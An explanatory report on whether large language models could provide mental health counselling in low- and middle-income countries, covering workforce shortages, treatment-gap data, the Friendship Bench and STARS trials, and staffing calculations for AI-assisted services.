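# Using Large Language Models for Mental Health Counselling Where Clinicians Are Scarce: Low- and Middle-Income Countries

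## The shortage of mental health workers in poorer countries

Governments, charities and companies have begun trying large language models (LLMs) as a way to give mental health counselling to people in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) who have no clinician within reach. An LLM is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text so that it can write a fluent reply to almost anything a person types. LMICs are all countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold. In some services the person in distress talks to the model directly, and in others the model helps a human counsellor.

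These services mostly treat depression and anxiety. Medicines help with both, as do short talking treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps patients change unhelpful thoughts and resume rewarding activities. Talking treatments need little equipment, but someone with the right training has to spend several hours with each patient over a few weeks, and most poorer countries have very few people who can do this.

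### Staff and money

For the latest edition of its survey of mental health services, *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) received replies from the health ministries of 144 of its 194 member states, and 132 of them supplied figures on staff. The median country has 13.5 specialised mental health workers per 100,000 people. This count includes psychiatrists, psychologists, mental health nurses, social workers and a few smaller professions, but not the general nurses and doctors who also see patients with depression.

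The table gives medians from WHO by the World Bank's income groups. Staff figures are per 100,000 people, and spending is by governments only.

| Income group | All specialised workers | Psychiatrists | Workers for children and adolescents | Spending per head (US$) | Share of government health spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| Lower-middle | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 1.0% |
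| Upper-middle | 19.3 | 1.7 | 2.14 | 2.35 | 1.4% |
| High | 67.2 | 7.0 | 4.56 | 65.89 | 4.3% |
| World | 13.5 | 1.5 | 1.51 | 2.69 | 2.1% |

At the low-income median, a country of 20 million people would have 220 mental health specialists, including 20 psychiatrists. At the high-income median, it would have more than 13,000 specialists. Among LMICs, the median number of specialists is about eight times higher in upper-middle-income countries than in lower-middle-income ones, so a single figure for all LMICs would hide differences that matter to planners. The Atlas uses "LMIC" for lower-middle-income countries alone, which confuses people who quote it. Planners calculate the unfilled counselling hours in a given place separately, using a staffing formula.

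These figures are medians of the numbers that ministries reported, and they give a country of one million people the same weight as a country of a billion. WHO suspects that they miss some staff outside government. Neither weakness comes close to explaining a sixtyfold difference between the richest and poorest groups of countries.

The spending figures are less reliable. Only 75 countries provided any, eight of them low-income, and ministries struggle to estimate the total because depression care in an ordinary clinic rarely has its own budget line. But even if the low-income median of four US cents per person were ten times too low, the true figure would be under half a dollar. Mental health's median share of government health spending worldwide was 2.1%, the same as in 2017 and 2020. Median spending rose from US$2.50 per person in 2017 to US$7.49 in 2020, then fell to US$2.69, but WHO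 thinks the fall probably reflects a change in which countries replied, with fewer high-spending European ones this time.

Much government spending on mental health doesn't reach people with ordinary depression. According to WHO's *World mental health today* (2025), psychiatric hospitals receive more than half of mental health spending in LMICs, compared with a quarter in high-income countries. Only 19% of the countries in the Atlas survey offer psychological treatment in at least three quarters of their primary care centres. In 28% of the surveyed countries, most patients pay more than half the cost of psychological therapy themselves.

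### The treatment gap for depression

The treatment gap is the share of people with a mental disorder who receive no treatment for it. The best recent estimates for depression use a somewhat stricter test, counting only people who received enough treatment to have a reasonable chance of benefit. Santomauro, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Service coverage for major depressive disorder*, set the minimum at either a month of medication with four doctor visits or eight psychotherapy visits with any professional. By that test, 9.1% of people with major depressive disorder worldwide received minimally adequate treatment in 2021. The share was 27.0% in high-income countries and 2.0% in sub-Saharan Africa, or about 700,000 people of nearly 37 million with the disorder.

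Treatment coverage varies considerably among other poorer regions. It was an estimated 5.7% in South Asia and 2.3% across Southeast Asia, East Asia and Oceania. Within Latin America, the estimates run from 2.0% in the Andean countries to 16.0% in the tropical region that includes Brazil. In *The global gap in treatment coverage for major depressive disorder*, Moitra, Santomauro and colleagues (2022) had earlier grouped countries by income and estimated coverage at 23% in high-income countries and 3% in low- and lower-middle-income ones. The two analyses broadly agree, but they share several researchers and much of their data, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

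A patient who saw a counsellor three times and then stopped counts as not having received adequate treatment, so the remaining 98% in sub-Saharan Africa includes people who received some care. The data are also limited, as Santomauro and colleagues had 32 studies from 31 countries. For a country with no survey of its own, their statistical model infers a figure from neighbouring countries and from an index of general health care quality.

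A shortage of staff is not the only reason for the treatment gap. Santomauro and colleagues could not separate people who found no service from people who had one nearby and did not want it. They cite research in which people with mild or moderate symptoms often saw no need for treatment or had doubts about it, whereas people with severe symptoms more often ran into failings of the health system. Stigma and clinic staff's difficulty in recognising depression also contribute. More counsellors, whether human or AI, would help people who are looking for one more than people who do not think of their problem as an illness.

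Coverage has risen very slowly since 2000 in all seven large regions in the analysis, but the global figure has not changed from its 2000 level of 9.2%. This is because the number of people with depression grew fastest in the regions with the least treatment, which offset the gains within regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, coverage rose from 1.8% to 2.0% over two decades, while the number of depressed people without adequate treatment roughly doubled, from about 18 million to 36 million.

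### Task-sharing and the Friendship Bench

Training enough psychiatrists and psychologists would take decades at present budgets. Health systems have therefore turned to task-sharing, which means training people without clinical degrees to deliver brief psychological treatments under supervision. These lay counsellors are often community health workers who already know the neighbourhood. Some projects now give them AI tools, but task-sharing predates these tools and does not depend on them.

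Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench is among the best-known examples of counselling by lay health workers. Dixon Chibanda of the University of Zimbabwe, who co-founded it, said in an account from King's College London that the country had ten psychiatrists for 15 million people, fewer per head than the low-income median in the Atlas. Many of the counsellors are older women, whom the programme calls "grandmother health providers". Each client has six one-to-one sessions of 45 minutes on a wooden bench in a quiet part of the clinic grounds.

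The treatment is problem-solving therapy, a structured way of working through a practical difficulty. Its three steps have Shona names. In *kuvhura pfungwa* ("opening the mind"), clients talk through the problems in their lives. In *kusimudzira* ("uplifting"), the client and counsellor choose one problem and think up possible solutions. In *kusimbisa* ("strengthening"), the client makes a detailed plan for carrying out the solution. A client might leave a session with a plan for approaching a landlord about late rent, and come back the next week to report how it went.

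Researchers tested the programme in a randomised trial in Harare, published in 2016. They randomly assigned 24 clinics, half to the Friendship Bench and half to a somewhat improved version of usual care, and recruited 573 adults who had screened positive for a common mental disorder, meaning depression or anxiety. Beji-Chauke (2025), introducing a later trial, reports a risk ratio of 0.21 after six months, which means that clients of the bench were about a fifth as likely as the comparison group to still have symptoms above the threshold. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.15 to 0.29. Few psychological treatments produce a difference that large, and it would probably shrink somewhat in routine use. The trial is still good evidence that people without degrees can do this work.

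The trial had few participants under 23, and teenagers seldom seek help. Beji-Chauke therefore compared the standard programme with a youth version for 16- to 19-year-olds, across 26 clinic areas in Harare. In the youth version, psychology undergraduates on a ten-month placement counselled clients in churches, community centres and schools as well as clinics. Of those offered counselling by the students, 95.6% completed at least one session, compared with 86.6% of those offered it by the adult health workers.

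Symptoms after six months were similar in the two groups. The odds of remaining above the threshold were lower with the students (odds ratio 0.65), but the interval, 0.36 to 1.17, included no difference. The youth version also cost more in total. Since both groups received counselling, the trial does not measure how much either version helped teenagers compared with no counselling. The uptake figure covers only young people whom the programme had already found and screened, so it does not measure how many in the city never reached a bench.

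Lay counsellors in the later trial had a lot of organisational support. More experienced staff were on call by mobile phone for clients with high scores, suicidal thoughts or hallucinations. The trial excluded people with psychosis or suicidal intent from the start and referred them elsewhere. Each new counsellor needs training, a supervisor, some kind of allowance, and somewhere to refer clients who are too ill for lay counselling. Adding counsellors is cheaper than adding psychologists, but the supervisors must come from the same small pool of staff.

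### How researchers read symptom scores

Nearly all trials of counselling, by people or by software, measure success with short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression, such as how often in the past two weeks the respondent has felt down or slept badly. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 27. The PHQ-8 omits the question on thoughts of death or self-harm. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21. On all three, a score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate symptoms. The Friendship Bench also uses the locally developed 14-point Shona Symptom Questionnaire.

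These tools screen people but do not diagnose them. Their thresholds can vary with language and setting. In Zimbabwe, Beji-Chauke used a validated cut-off of 11 on the PHQ-9 instead of 10. Any cut-off also loses information about how much a client has changed. If the threshold on the Shona questionnaire is 8, a client who goes from 8 to 7 counts as recovered, while a client who improves far more, from 14 to 9, does not. Trials are easier to judge when they report both the average score and the share of people above a threshold.

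To compare trials that used different questionnaires, researchers convert each result to an effect size in standard deviations (SD). They divide the difference in average score between two groups by the usual spread of scores. When planning the youth trial, for instance, Beji-Chauke used the SD of 3.6 points from the original Friendship Bench trial and aimed to detect a difference of 1.3 points, an effect size of 0.36 SD (1.3 ÷ 3.6).

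By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect of 0.36 SD means the average person in the better group is doing better than about 64% of the other group. A single patient may find that hard to notice, but it adds up to a great deal of relief across a million patients if the service is cheap enough to reach them.

An effect size depends on what a treatment is compared with. The Friendship Bench did very well against usual care, which in most clinics is very little. The difference between two versions of the programme was too small to detect, but that doesn't mean the programme was ineffective. The same caution applies when a chatbot does better than a waiting list on which people receive no care.

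### Rule-based chatbots and LLM counsellors

WHO argues that countries will have to rely on more than specialists and primary care staff, and lists self-help and digital technologies among the options. The word "chatbot" is used for two quite different kinds of software.

A rule-based chatbot follows a written decision tree. Its creators, often psychologists, write every message in advance, along with the rules for which message comes next. The user usually taps a button or types a short answer, and the program looks up the matching branch. Some of these programs use machine learning to sort the user's text into a category, but the reply still comes from the script. An LLM counsellor has no script and generates each reply a word fragment at a time, based on its training, the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions. The same message sent twice may well produce two different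 replies.

Suppose a woman types that she cannot sleep because her brother has lost his job and the family owes two months' rent. A rule-based chatbot would probably pick out the word "sleep" and send its lesson on sleep, which might be a good one. An LLM counsellor can reply about the rent and the brother, then suggest that she choose one problem to start with, much as a counsellor on the bench would. But it can also tell her about a rent relief scheme that does not exist, which a rule-based chatbot would do only if one of its authors had written that error into it.

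Developers can combine the two, for example by letting a model write ordinary replies while a fixed script takes over whenever a message suggests danger. The choice affects whoever has to approve the service, because a clinician can read a rule-based chatbot's entire script before anyone uses it, but an LLM counsellor has no complete script. Checking an LLM counsellor means running many trial conversations, reading a sample of the real ones and accepting that some replies will reach users before any clinician has seen them.

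## Estimating the need and what an AI counsellor could cover

Before choosing an AI service, a planner has to know how many counselling sessions the population needs and how many the existing staff can deliver. Health planners use a short formula for this:

workers needed = (population × prevalence × target coverage × sessions per case) ÷ sessions one worker delivers in a year

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disorder. Target coverage is the share of those people whom the planner intends to treat.

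### A worked example

This example uses round, illustrative numbers for all its inputs. In a country with 20 million adults, 8% of whom have depression or anxiety, 1.6 million people have one or both conditions. If the government aims to treat 30% of them each year, 480,000 people would need eight sessions each, or 3.84 million sessions in total. A counsellor who sees four or five clients on each of 225 working days delivers about 1,000 sessions a year. The country would therefore need about 3,840 counsellors, or 19 per 100,000 adults.

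A low-income country with 20 million adults typically has about 40 million people, since about half the population is under 18. At the Atlas median, it would have about 440 specialised mental health workers of all kinds. *Mental health interventions by lay counsellors* reports that in many places patients with severe illness take up most of these workers' time.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

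| Input changed | Low value | Workers needed | High value | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target coverage | 10% | 1,280 | 45% | 5,760 |
| Sessions per case | 4 | 1,920 | 12 | 5,760 |
| Prevalence | 5% | 2,400 | 11% | 5,280 |
| Sessions per worker per year | 1,500 | 2,560 | 750 | 5,120 |

Doubling coverage has the same effect as doubling the number of sessions, because the formula only involves multiplication and division. But coverage can reasonably vary more than any other input. In a costing exercise for adolescents with depression and anxiety, *The economic case for increased investment in the treatment of adolescents* puts current coverage at 10% in both Colombia and South Africa, with targets of 35% and 45% respectively. Coverage is also the only input that is purely a policy choice, so a government can cut its estimated shortage by two thirds by lowering its target from 30%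 to 10%, without treating any more people.

Prevalence is less certain than it appears in the table. Only 21% of the low-income countries that answered WHO's survey had carried out a national mental health survey in the previous ten years. Planners in the rest have to use a figure from elsewhere.

The formula also assumes that each session has one client. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, 2026) describes the Shamiri programme in Kenyan secondary schools, where young lay counsellors lead weekly groups of 6 to 15 students for four weeks. With ten clients in every session, the example would need 384 workers instead of 3,840. Groups don't suit everyone, and adults are harder to gather than pupils, but a planner should run this calculation before concluding that only software can close the gap.

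### Published estimates

The standard estimate for LMICs comes from Bruckner, Scheffler and colleagues (2011), in *The mental health workforce gap in low- and middle-income countries*. They applied a longer version of the formula to 58 countries and to eight problems that WHO treats as priorities, including depression, schizophrenia, epilepsy, dementia and alcohol abuse. They set a coverage target for each problem based on its severity, how easily health workers can detect it and how likely patients are to seek care. The targets were 80% for schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts and 33% for depression.

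For outpatient care, they divided the expected visits by 2,475 a year, or 11 consultations a day for 225 days. That rate would be hard to sustain in counselling, because eleven 45-minute sessions would take more than eight hours a day before notes or travel. For hospital care, they used bed-days and the usual number of staff per bed.

The 58 countries needed 362,000 mental health workers, or 22.3 per 100,000 people in the low-income countries and 26.7 in the middle-income ones. They were short of 239,000 workers: about 11,000 psychiatrists, 128,000 nurses and 100,000 psychosocial care providers (psychologists, social workers and occupational therapists). Every low-income country had a shortage, as did 59% of the middle-income countries.

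When Bruckner and colleagues cut their coverage targets substantially, the average gap fell from 11 workers per 100,000 people to 4. Raising or lowering the number of outpatient consultations per worker by 20% changed the gap little. Coverage therefore mattered most among the inputs they varied, as in the simple example.

*Human resources for mental health* (Scheffler, 2011), by largely the same team, extended the calculation to all 144 LMICs and estimated a shortage of 1.18 million workers in 2005. Filling it would have cost about US$4.4 billion a year in wages, or some US$3,700 per worker. At that wage, the 3,840 counsellors in the example would cost about US$14 million a year, though lay counsellors would cost less. The US$14 million is 36 cents per inhabitant, nine times what the median low-income government spends on all mental health care.

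These figures are rough and old. The 58 countries were those able and willing to supply data, most of the prevalence figures were regional, and the method assumed that services run the same way everywhere. Later work has nevertheless reused the benchmark of 22.3 workers per 100,000 people. *Scaling up mental health services in Sudan*, for example, multiplies it by a population of 38 million to get 8,474 workers, compared with about 530 in post. That total includes ward nurses and staff for dementia and epilepsy, so it is not a count of missing counsellors.

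A newer estimate by Mishra, Khanal and colleagues, in *Estimating mental health care shortfalls between patient's need and health system capacity*, counts visits to doctors in 144 countries, using prevalence data for 2021. The researchers assume that a psychiatrist sees 20 patients a day for 200 days a year, or 4,000 visits, and that other doctors spend a tenth of their time on mental health. For every 100,000 people, low-income countries have 0.08 psychiatrists and 17.8 doctors, enough for about 7,400 visits a year. Roughly 14,000 of those people have a mental disorder, so there is about half a visit for each, compared with twelve in the main scenario. They also assume that everyone with a disorder should see a doctor, so their deficits are best read as an upper limit.

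### What conversation can treat

An LLM counsellor provides conversation, but much of the shortage is in other kinds of work. Of the 362,000 workers in the estimate by Bruckner and colleagues, 147,000 (41%) were psychosocial care providers, whose main job is talking treatment and social support. Even an excellent AI counsellor could do little of the work that most of the others do.

Psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality through hallucinations or delusions, usually needs medicine and someone who notices when the patient stops taking it. Fewer than 10% of people with psychosis in low-income countries receive care, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*, and counselling software will hardly change that figure.

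The Colombian and South African plan treats mild depression with talking treatment alone and adds antidepressants for moderate to severe cases. Someone with a licence has to prescribe these drugs, and most primary care centres in poorer countries cannot supply them. WHO found that only 16% of low-income and 11% of lower-middle-income countries had drug treatment for mental disorders in at least three quarters of their centres.

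Diagnosis is a third limit. A high score on a questionnaire may reflect bereavement, an underactive thyroid or the depressed phase of bipolar disorder, and each needs different treatment. Kakuma, Minas and colleagues (2011), in *Human resources for mental health care*, reviewed studies from LMICs and concluded that trained non-specialists can handle simpler cases, but that diagnosis and complex cases still require specialists. A person who has just taken poison needs transport and a hospital. Software can only recognise such a crisis and alert someone who can come.

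That still leaves a very large number of people with mild or moderate depression or anxiety. Some treatments for these conditions are simple enough to put into software. In behavioural activation, for instance, clients record their mood and schedule rewarding activities. *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* describes these techniques as easy to teach and well suited to non-specialists.

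A planner can add an AI counsellor to the formula. Suppose that 60% of the 480,000 people in the example have mild or moderate symptoms and accept an AI counsellor. The other 192,000 still need eight sessions each with a person, which requires 1,536 counsellors. If one in ten AI users also needs to be passed to a human for three sessions, that requires another 86. The total is 1,622 counsellors instead of 3,840, a cut of 58%, but still nearly four times the number of specialists in the country.

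The result depends heavily on how many AI users eventually need a full course with a person. If three in ten did, the total would be 2,227. The calculation also counts a course of AI conversations as equal to eight sessions with a counsellor, and only trials can show whether it is.

### The case for scale

Advocates of AI counselling often argue along these lines:

1. The need for counselling in poorer countries is vast.
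2. Training more people cannot meet it soon.
3. Serving one more user with AI costs very little.
4. Therefore AI should fill the gap.

The conclusion needs a further assumption, that AI counselling does more good than no counselling. But the three stated premises deserve testing as well.

The need is vast by every published estimate. Even the most cautious scenario of Bruckner and colleagues leaves a shortage of four workers per 100,000 people, more than three times the median total specialised workforce in low-income countries. But all these calculations define need as the number of people with a disorder, rather than the number who would use a service if one opened.

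Training has not ended the shortage of specialists. The worldwide median rose from 9.1 mental health workers per 100,000 people in 2017 to 13.1 in 2020, but only to 13.5 in 2024, and some of the change may be due to different countries replying each time. Kakuma and colleagues reported that only 55% of low-income countries had a training programme for psychiatrists. Many graduates also leave. In 2007 Sri Lanka had 25 psychiatrists for 20 million people, while 142 psychiatrists who had trained there were working in Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

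Lay counsellors can be trained in days. Shamiri trains its counsellors in two days, and *Management of Depression in Chronic Care Patients Using a Task-Sharing Approach* describes HIV counsellors in South Africa who learned in five days to deliver a depression treatment. Sri Lanka responded to its shortage by giving doctors three months of psychiatric training and recruiting community volunteers. In the month when researchers counted, 128 of these volunteers were supporting more than 1,500 people with mental disorders.

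Supervision is slower to expand. Shamiri's supervisors have at least a bachelor's degree in clinical or counselling psychology, train for about three months and look after roughly ten lay counsellors each. At that ratio, the 3,840 counsellors in the example need 384 supervisors. At the Atlas median, a low-income country of 40 million people would have about 40 psychologists. A government could therefore train thousands of lay counsellors within a year or two and still have far too few supervisors, so the premise holds, but more narrowly than its advocates usually state it.

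Making existing staff more productive would not help much either. If the 440 specialists in the example all worked 20% faster, the gain would equal 88 extra workers. Lawrence, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2025), in *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training*, make this point against AI tools that only save clinicians paperwork. They accept that the need is vast and that ordinary training is slow, but they conclude that AI should train people by playing clients in practice sessions and giving feedback. Three of them work for Google, and another works for ReflexAI, whose product is their case study. They also concede that such tools have not yet been shown to make counsellors more competent. Still, their argument shows that vast need and slow training do not by themselves favour an AI that talks to patients.

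The claim about cost is true of the computing but less true of the service around it. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested Mindsurf, a Mexican app with a CBT-based AI conversational agent, and describes it as cheap to extend to more users. But mental health professionals read a sample of its conversations, and a separate AI system flags messages that suggest acute distress so that they can be reviewed and possibly followed up. That work grows with the number of users. In the example, the cost of the AI service includes the 86 counsellors who handle escalations, and they will be the hardest part for a country with few clinicians to supply.

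### Supply shortage or low demand

The main objection to the argument for scale is that much of the treatment gap would remain even if every clinic had a counsellor with free appointments. *Psychotherapy Access Barriers and Interest in Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Starvaggi and Lorenzo-Luaces, 2025) cites WHO surveys from 24 countries in which only 38% of people with a recent mental disorder thought they needed treatment. If that average held in the example, 608,000 of the 1.6 million people with depression or anxiety would see a need for help, and the 30% coverage target would mean treating 79% of them. Coverage above 38% would require persuading some of the others that they need treatment.

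People drop out at later stages too. *Effective Treatment for Mental and Substance Use Disorders in 21 Countries* (Vigo, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with nearly 57,000 people and found that only 6.9% of those with a disorder received effective treatment. HealthDay's summary of the study, *Few Individuals With Mental, Substance Use Disorders Receive Guideline-Consistent Treatment* (2025), lists three major barriers: many people saw no need for treatment, many who did never contacted a service, and treatment that met a minimum standard was often still ineffective.

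The reasons people go without treatment differ from place to place. *Treatment gap and barriers for mental health care* surveyed 1,983 adults in Chitwan district, Nepal. Of those who screened positive for depression, 8.1% had received treatment in the past year. The main barriers were the cost of care, the fear of seeming "weak" or "crazy", and being too unwell to ask for help. Governments and charities can remove the cost barrier by paying for care, but WHO's figures suggest that few poor countries have done so. Most patients pay a fifth or less of the price of psychological therapy in only 21% of low-income countries.

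Attitudes matter more where care is more affordable. About half of the untreated people in *Barriers to Mental Health Treatment in the Saudi National Mental Health Survey* thought they needed no help. Of those who saw a need, 82% wanted to handle the problem on their own, and only about one in ten reported a practical obstacle such as cost or distance. Saudi Arabia is a high-income country, so these proportions probably understate the role of cost in poorer countries.

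A trial in India could help to separate the two explanations. According to its protocol, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of a community intervention in enhancing access to care*, primary care clinics offer a proven talking treatment for depression, and in some areas community volunteers also encourage people to use it. If the volunteers raise attendance, low demand was holding treatment back even where it was available. A planner who cannot run a trial can learn something similar by checking whether existing counsellors have empty appointments or a waiting list.

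### Whether private access raises demand

Supporters of AI counselling reply that software changes demand as well as supply. A person can use it at home at midnight, without paying a bus fare or losing a day's wages, and without a neighbour seeing them at the clinic. Angelucci and colleagues make this argument in their economic model of the Mexican app, in which digital care reduces both the expense of seeking help and the other obstacles to it. The argument fits the barriers reported in Nepal well, since a low price and privacy might reduce both cost and the fear of other people's judgement.

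Their trial partly supports the reply. They randomly assigned 1,964 women with psychological distress to free use of the app or to a control group. Women with the app were 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month, and the increase was among those who were more distressed at the start. This suggests that a private first step can make it easier to see a therapist, although the app could also have made therapy more useful to them.

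The trial can't show whether such an app reaches people who do not want help, because everyone in it had answered an advertisement. The Facebook and Instagram advertisements reached 825,727 users, of whom 31,259, or just under 4%, clicked through. The researchers then kept only women aged 18 to 50 with distress and limited incomes, so the number who joined is a poor guide to uptake in general. These women were comfortable with technology and already interested in digital support, so they resemble the 38% who see a need more than the 62% who do not.

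Evidence from the United States is less encouraging. Starvaggi and Lorenzo-Luaces surveyed 971 distressed American adults, 640 of whom had not had psychotherapy in the past year. The main reason was attitudinal for 52.5% of these, such as seeing no need for treatment, and practical for 38.1%, such as cost. The researchers then described an online self-help programme with weekly calls from a coach. The odds of being interested in it were 0.44 times as high among people with an attitudinal reason as among those with a practical one. People who had already used psychotherapy were the most interested.

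Respondents were judging only a description, and a weekly video call with a coach offers much less privacy than a chatbot. People who want to handle a problem alone might accept software that involves no other person. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that digital delivery alone persuades people who see no need for treatment. The wording of the offer may matter more. The Mexican advertisements referred to emotional well-being, and a service advertised as help with sleep or worry might attract people who would never seek treatment for depression.

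If private access does bring in new people, some will also want a human counsellor. The women in Mexico evidently found therapists to see, but they live in an upper-middle-income country. If 5% of the 288,000 AI users in the example asked for a full course with a person, on top of those whom the software had escalated, the country would need another 115 counsellors.

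## Choosing the AI's role: alone, with a human helper, or behind a lay counsellor

The number of staff a country still needs after introducing AI depends largely on what it uses the AI to do. In the worked example, 288,000 people with mild or moderate symptoms used an LLM counsellor, and humans spoke only to those the software escalated. A planner could instead give each user a human helper who phones once a week. Or lay counsellors could keep doing all the counselling, while AI checks their sessions, coaches them or helps them prepare.

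### An LLM counsellor working alone

An LLM counsellor working alone writes every reply, and a human joins the conversation only if something goes wrong. The organisation that runs the service is responsible for what the model writes. It can put a clinician in charge, but that clinician will see only a sample of the conversations.

This arrangement takes the least staff time. In the example, one user in ten needed three sessions with a human and the rest needed none. If a session lasts 45 minutes, as on the Friendship Bench, the average is 13.5 minutes of staff time per user.

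The first problem is usually that people stop using the service. *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention* (Keyan, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of self-guided online programmes for depression in which fewer than a quarter of adults finished all the content. An LLM might hold people's attention longer than a series of web pages.

*Early Deployment of an Integrated Digital Platform (shamiriOS)* (Lilan, Osborn and colleagues, 2026) describes Rafi, a Kenyan app that offers students mood check-ins, self-help exercises and a way to book a therapist. At Mount Kenya University about three quarters of the students registered, and 508 of 1,008 booked therapy sessions. Use of the self-guided features fell almost to zero within nine months. Rafi isn't an LLM counsellor, but its users seem to have valued it more as a way to reach a human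 therapist than as a substitute for one.

When someone stops using a chatbot that has no human helper, staff can't tell whether she feels better, got bored or is in serious trouble. Missing a person in danger is rarer than losing a bored one, but much worse. AI chatbots can still help with depression, which they reduced by 0.40 SD on average across the ten studies in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, but they had no detectable effect on anxiety.

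### A chatbot with a human helper: the STARS trial

WHO developed STARS (Scalable Technology for Adolescents and youth to Reduce Stress), a guided programme for young people in LMICs in which a rule-based chatbot teaches the lessons and a human helper makes short phone calls. Keyan and colleagues report that its designers consulted 236 adolescents in Pakistan, the West Bank and Gaza, Jamaica, South Africa and Nepal, and later adapted it with young adults in Jordan. The adolescents clearly preferred a chatbot to the other formats they tried. They disliked long written explanations and enjoyed stories about characters with problems like their own.

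Jordanian users know the chatbot as Salam. Its ten lessons take 20 to 25 minutes each, and users aim to finish two a week. The first two introduce the programme and explain emotions. Two more teach slow breathing and other ways of calming down, two cover behavioural activation, and one covers solving practical problems. The eighth and ninth help users question harsh thoughts about themselves, and the tenth reviews the skills and plans for setbacks. Salam sends short messages, and users choose from prewritten replies.

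A helper phones each user for about 15 minutes once a week for five weeks. The helpers are non-clinicians with five days' training and a clinical supervisor. They encourage users, explain anything unclear and help them apply the exercises to their own lives, but they do not deliver therapy.

The trial's protocol, *Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress* (Akhtar, de Graaff and colleagues, 2024), describes how the researchers recruited people aged 18 to 21 across Jordan, including Syrian refugees, through social media and posters in clinics, universities and community centres. Applicants needed a score of at least 20 on a ten-question distress scale and access to a phone or computer, which could be one at a participating centre. The researchers excluded anyone at imminent risk of suicide and directed them to a helpline.

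The researchers enrolled 344 people, and software randomly assigned each one to STARS or to enhanced usual care, which meant basic information about depression and anxiety and a list of organisations offering support. Participants filled in the Hopkins Symptom Checklist, which scores depression and anxiety, at the start, after eight weeks and three months later. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of a guided mental health chatbot for youth living in Jordan* (2023), shows that the researchers named these main outcomes before enrolling anyone and did not change them afterwards.

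Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues (January 2026) report in *A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* that, at the three-month assessment, the STARS group had improved more than the comparison group by 0.70 SD on anxiety and 0.61 SD on depression. The average STARS participant was therefore doing better than roughly 76% of the comparison group on anxiety and 73% on depression. General distress, daily functioning and well-being also improved more with STARS, and people with more severe symptoms benefited about as much as the others.

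Participants finished an average of 7.4 of the ten lessons, and two thirds finished at least seven. Elrha, the trial's funder, reports in *Effectiveness of a self-help chatbot for conflict-affected youth* that participants took an average of four of the five calls and that the researchers recorded no adverse events.

These are large effects for a programme that takes so little staff time, but there are reasons to expect smaller ones elsewhere. Participants knew which group they were in and scored their own symptoms, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The comparison group received hardly any help, and WHO both designed the programme and sponsored its trial. The programme may still have a real benefit, but a planner should probably assume an effect closer to the 0.40 SD of the pooled chatbot studies.

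A harder problem is that the trial had no group that got only the chatbot or only the calls. An hour or so on the phone with a friendly listener might explain a good part of the improvement. If so, a government that kept the chatbot and dropped the calls would lose that part.

Five 15-minute STARS calls take 75 minutes per user, or about an hour if the user answers four, compared with 270 minutes for a full Friendship Bench course. In the worked example, a counsellor delivers 1,000 sessions of 45 minutes a year, or 750 hours of contact. A helper who spent those hours on STARS calls could support 600 users a year, so 288,000 users would need 480 helpers. At Shamiri's ratio of one supervisor to ten lay workers, those helpers would need 48 supervisors, more than the 40 or so psychologists in the country.

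### What carries over from STARS to LLMs

An LLM counsellor could keep most of the structure of STARS, including the ten-lesson sequence, the weekly calls, the five-day training and the rule that helpers encourage but do not treat. The evidence that young Jordanians will accept lessons from a machine and calls from a non-specialist is also relevant to an LLM counsellor.

The absence of adverse events among users of a fixed script is very weak evidence that an LLM, which composes new replies for each person, is safe. We also can't assume the same effect sizes, because an LLM counsellor might deliver the lessons better or worse than the script.

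There is a good argument that an LLM would deliver these lessons better. When 26 South African adolescents tried an early version of STARS, they found the ready-made replies restrictive and wanted to type their own. A Jordanian who completed the programme complained, "Sometimes I feel like I am talking with a machine." An LLM would largely fix this, and it could also relate the problem-solving lesson to, say, a user's quarrel with her father.

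On the other hand, a rule-based chatbot reliably moves on to the next lesson, while an LLM counsellor can spend five weeks in sympathetic conversation about a quarrel and never reach behavioural activation. Pooled trials so far haven't shown that AI chatbots work better than scripted ones. In *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, rule-based chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.33 SD and AI-based ones by 0.16 SD, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that scripts work better either.

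The helper's job also changes. All STARS users follow the same path, so a helper who knows the lessons knows roughly what the user has just read. With an LLM, the helper would have to read a transcript or trust a summary. Five minutes of reading before each call would raise the number of helpers needed in the example from 480 to 640. Some users would also object to a stranger reading what they typed in private.

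A cautious design would keep the fixed lessons and let the model answer questions about them. That might preserve much of what worked in Jordan, but it would be a new programme and would need its own trial.

### Scaling up STARS

WHO has not yet released STARS for general use. According to Elrha, the decision depends on a further trial in Lithuania, a high-income country. In *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health*, Dardas, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people in Jordan about what a wider rollout would involve. They spoke to eight young users (half of whom had finished fewer than eight lessons), four helpers, the clinical supervisor, and eight people from government, charities and universities.

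The fixed length of the calls was one difficulty. One helper said that some users could talk for only seven or eight minutes and others for more than 20, and that she found it hard to cut people off. Users described the calls as a main source of support and wanted more of them. But if helpers let all users talk as long as they want, the calls will slowly turn into counselling by people with five days' training, and each helper will reach fewer users.

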